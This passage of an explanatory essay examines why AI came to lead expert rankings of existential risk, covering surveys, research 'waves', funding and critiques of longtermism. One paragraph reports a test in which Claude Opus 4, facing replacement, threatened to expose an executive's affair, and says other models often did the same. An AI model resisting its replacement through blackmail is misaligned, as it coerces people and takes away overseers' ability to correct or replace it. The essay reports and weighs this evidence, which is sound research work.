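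Later progress does not seem to have made specialists much more worried either. Their estimates were not clearly higher in 2026 than in 2022, though different people answered. One reason may be that the questions covered the period up to 2100. Someone who already expected superintelligence well before then had less reason to raise their estimate after ChatGPT than someone who had never expected it.

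Officials mostly looked a few years ahead, so it mattered a great deal to them whether capable systems existed. The UN panel of 2004 and the World Economic Forum's early reports left AI out. The British government classed it as a chronic risk in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and the UN included it in its survey in 2024. Existing systems can cause or worsen most of the harms that officials stress, which also fits this explanation.

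However, the American law that led to RAND's assessment was already before Congress when ChatGPT came out. Cremer and Kemp noted in 2021 that the UN Secretary-General had taken up ideas about existential risk in his plans for the organisation, that Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had referred to Toby Ord, and that a think tank was passing leading scholars' advice to the British government. So officials had heard about existential risk before ChatGPT came out, and progress in AI probably gave them a reason to act on it.

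It also changed what insiders were willing to say in public. The best-known scientist in nanotechnology had publicly rejected the danger, partly because he thought talk of it threatened support for research. The robot specialists at the MIT conference in 2000 had been just as dismissive. But in 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction. A minister with no technical training could reasonably give that a lot of weight. Warnings about nanotechnology never had comparable support from the people building it.

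### Better arguments and worse behaviour

The fear of dangerous machines is much older than the lists. Beard and Torres trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by independent machines to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. They credit Jack Williamson's 1947 short story "With Folded Hands" with the first account of machines that end humanity because their values do not match ours.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case for worrying about AI at much greater length than the few sentences he had given it in 2002. It came too late to affect the Oxford poll, but it may have helped spread the worry beyond specialists. Rees, for example, sounded more concerned about machine intelligence in 2015 than he had a year earlier. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the book, because neural networks were also improving quickly in those years and donors were starting to fund AI safety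 work.

People also disagree about how good the arguments are. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found a fragmented debate with many bold claims that often lacked support, including models of runaway growth and speculative calculations of when AI would pass a point of no return. They also found that some authors imagined AI as too much like a person, a habit Yudkowsky had warned against in 2008. The review did not cover books like Bostrom's or the tests that AI companies run on their own models.

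Such tests have become a new kind of evidence. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional firm. The model read in the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Leading models from other companies often did the same.

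Bostrom's 2002 entry assumed, without examining the point, that nobody would switch the machine off in time, and the experiment is directly relevant to that assumption. It shows that a model can take harmful steps to prevent its own replacement without being told to, but not that it would succeed, or how often such a situation would arise outside an experiment that left the model few other options. Evidence like this came too late to explain why specialists put AI first in 2008, 2020 or 2022.

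### Whom the surveys asked

The choice of respondents can explain AI's rise on the lists only if that choice changed over time. A survey of people who work on AI risk will probably produce high figures for it, and several of the early lists drew on one man, Moravec.

Beard and Torres report that a large share of scholars of existential risk, perhaps a substantial majority, now belong to effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009. They also say the field is still overwhelmingly white, male and English-speaking, with its institutes at a few wealthy universities. A researcher who surveyed "experts in existential risk" in 2020 was therefore drawing on a larger group than in 2008, but one with a more definite shared outlook.

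The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also ranked AI first for extinction, though few of them had attended effective altruism meetups. They gave it a much lower probability than the AI experts did. The choice of respondents seems to affect the size of the estimate much more than AI's rank.

In the UN's 2024 survey, AI ranked higher in parts of Asia and in North Africa than in Europe and North America, which is further evidence against the idea that only a Western elite worries about AI. However, the samples were small, and the survey's definition of AI risk stressed social harms.

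### Three waves of research

In a history first published in 2020, Beard and Torres divide the field into three "waves", each with its own idea of what a catastrophe is and how to study it.

| Wave | Main idea | Dangers it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| First, from about 2002 | Humanity should become something greater, and failing to do so would be a disaster | New technologies, including nanotechnology and superintelligence |
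| Second, from about 2009 | People should do the most good they can, and most of those they could help have not been born | AI and engineered disease |
| Third, from about 2014 | Disasters arise from weaknesses in connected systems | Climate change, damage to ecosystems, and the nearer-term effects of AI on society |

Members of the first wave shared Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future. They traced the path from a single cause, such as an asteroid or a badly programmed machine, to the end of humanity, and then looked for a place to interrupt it. Beard and Torres think this approach works only when a few simple paths lead to disaster.

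Effective altruists brought in the second wave and much more money. Many of them accept "longtermism", the view that the long-term future should be a leading moral priority because so many people could live in it. This view can reverse the order of a list. Suppose danger A has a 50% chance of killing 100 million people, and danger B has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. If we count only people now alive, A is worse, with 50 million expected deaths against 8 million. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the figure Bostrom used in 2013, B is far worse, with an expected loss of 10¹³ lives. Nuclear terrorism is like A, while most longtermists think AI is like B.

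Effective altruists also choose problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Beard and Torres point out that many of them put AI first because few people were working on it and extra effort might help, not necessarily because they thought it the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Climate change and nuclear security already had far more people and money. A funder's priorities are therefore a poor guide to which danger the funder thinks is most likely.

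Members of the third wave ask why a shock turns into a catastrophe. A group at Cambridge that included Rees proposed in 2018 that researchers look for a vital system that fails, a way for the failure to spread around the world, and a reason nobody stops it. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who study disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, distinguish a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. When a volcano erupts, for example, the eruption is the hazard, farms that fail in weak sunlight are the vulnerability, and the dimming of the sun, which links the two, is the exposure.

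The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, whom Beard and Torres also place in this wave, accuses the field of preferring "sexy" risks, which are sudden, fit neatly into one academic subject, and support a flattering view of human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks, such as the loss of topsoil or a shortage of fresh water, build up slowly and require experts from several fields.

The waves are a convenient way to sort ideas, but they overlap, and Beard and Torres stress that later waves did not replace earlier ones. Many scholars have moved between them. Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, so they are not neutral about it. Their account explains why nanotechnology and AI appeared on the early lists better than it explains what happened to them later. If the third wave had shaped the lists, AI should have lost ground to climate change and ecological damage after about 2014, but it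 did not do so on the specialists' lists.

### Did values and money choose the dangers?

Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group with unusual values has had too much influence over which dangers count. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, longtermism and the belief that people should maximise the total well-being in the universe.

Cremer and Kemp also object to how researchers identify dangers. Researchers who look for a single thing that could kill everyone need a complete story from cause to extinction. Climate scientists have a lot of data to limit the stories they can tell, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so it is hard to rule out any story about one. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that works like this "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much each danger adds to the overall chance of extinction,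 including by making other dangers worse.

Their figures on funding show how much money went to AI. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given:

- $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential;
- $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness;
- $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks.

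AI received about 59% of the total, nearly twice as much as biosecurity. Other wealthy donors supported the field. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Beard and Torres date to 2014, and Jaan Tallinn helped found the Cambridge centre in 2012.

Donors probably did not put AI at the top of the lists, since they gave most of this money after the Oxford poll. But they may have kept it there, because grants pay for researchers, who produce more arguments and then answer the next survey of experts. Beard and Torres also suspect that some scholars kept criticism to themselves for fear that resources would go elsewhere. If so, published opinion would look more united than it was.

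The founders' values help explain why AI and nanotechnology both appeared on the lists so early, but not why their positions later diverged. Nanotechnology was at least as speculative as AI, and it suited transhumanist hopes just as well. Drexler's assemblers were supposed to bring perfect manufacturing, something close to immortality and the settlement of the solar system. Nanotechnology was also a "sexy" risk by Kuhlemann's definition. If these qualities were enough to keep a danger on the lists, it would still be near the top. The most obvious difference between the two is that AI kept improving.

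Cremer and Kemp make a stronger argument about remedies. They noticed that scholars of existential risk were often willing to ban dangerous experiments in biology, but usually recommended research to make advanced AI safe instead of measures to delay or stop it. They suspect this is because AI is central to the future these scholars hope for, whereas experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. They cite the 1976 treaty against changing the weather or environment as a weapon of war to show that governments can hold back a technology. Their criticism fits Bostrom in 2002, who wanted superintelligence early, better than it fits the field today. In 2023 Yudkowsky, who had once hoped to build a friendly superintelligence himself, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems.

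Émile Torres, who wrote the history with Beard, attacked longtermism more fiercely in two essays, objecting among other things to Bostrom's description of past wars and epidemics as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Balwit (2021) answered in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* that a longtermist need not accept transhumanism, the settlement of space or the goal of maximising total well-being. She added that longtermists know new technology is dangerous and are working to make it safer. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit had got almost everything wrong, and pointed out that she worked at Bostrom's institute and was defending her employer.

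Balwit's job is a reason to read her carefully, but it does not show that she is wrong. Cremer worked at the same institute when she criticised its ideas, and Kemp worked at the Cambridge centre. On the main point, both sides are partly right. Under nearly every moral theory, causing human extinction is a terrible wrong, as Beard and Torres accept, so people can worry about a machine that might kill everyone without accepting longtermism. Longtermism matters when people compare a small chance of extinction with a large chance of a lesser disaster, but it does not affect how likely AI is to cause either.

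Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,437 documents in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, which they describe as the first systematic analysis of the field's literature. They found that the field had grown considerably over two decades, but that little research had examined the field itself. Kemp, one of the field's critics, is a co-author.

### Have natural dangers been crowded out?

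The volcanologist Bill McGuire complained in Oxford University Press's *The biggest threat to the world is still ourselves* (2014) that people seemed to fear only dangers of their own making, such as nuclear terrorism, robots, runaway nanotechnology and physics experiments. He said they could speculate at length about AI but treated the worldwide economic damage from the next great Tokyo earthquake as "small beer". He thought the obsession with technology also distracted people from climate change, which he considered the greatest danger the world had ever faced.

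McGuire argued that man-made disasters happen only if people allow them, whereas a super-eruption or a large impact is certain to come eventually. But an event that is certain eventually can still be unlikely this century. If super-eruptions occur about once in 15,000 years, as RAND estimated, the chance of one in the next hundred years is about 0.7%, and the chance doesn't reach one half for more than 10,000 years.

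Extinction from natural causes is less likely still. Cremer and Kemp cite an upper limit of 1 in 14,000 per year and a best guess of no more than 0.05% per century. The limit is based on how long our species has survived. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been (1 − 1/14,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a million. Cremer and Kemp caution that the calculation assumes people today are exactly as vulnerable as people in the Stone Age. This caveat helps McGuire's case, because hunter-gatherers had no power grids or global food trade to lose, though they also had no grain stores or medicine.

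Climate change, McGuire's main example, weakens his other point, that we can control man-made dangers. People cause it and could stop it, yet he saw little chance of keeping warming below 2°C. A danger can be avoidable in principle and still very likely because no single person or government is in control, and the same could be true of AI.

Environmental dangers still take the top three places in the World Economic Forum's latest ten-year ranking. McGuire's complaint is fairer when he asks why so few people prepare for rare natural disasters that humanity would survive. Cremer and Kemp give an example from his own subject. Ord considers super-eruptions because they might end civilisation, but a much smaller eruption in the wrong place could also cause a global catastrophe if it cut off infrastructure the rest of the world depends on.
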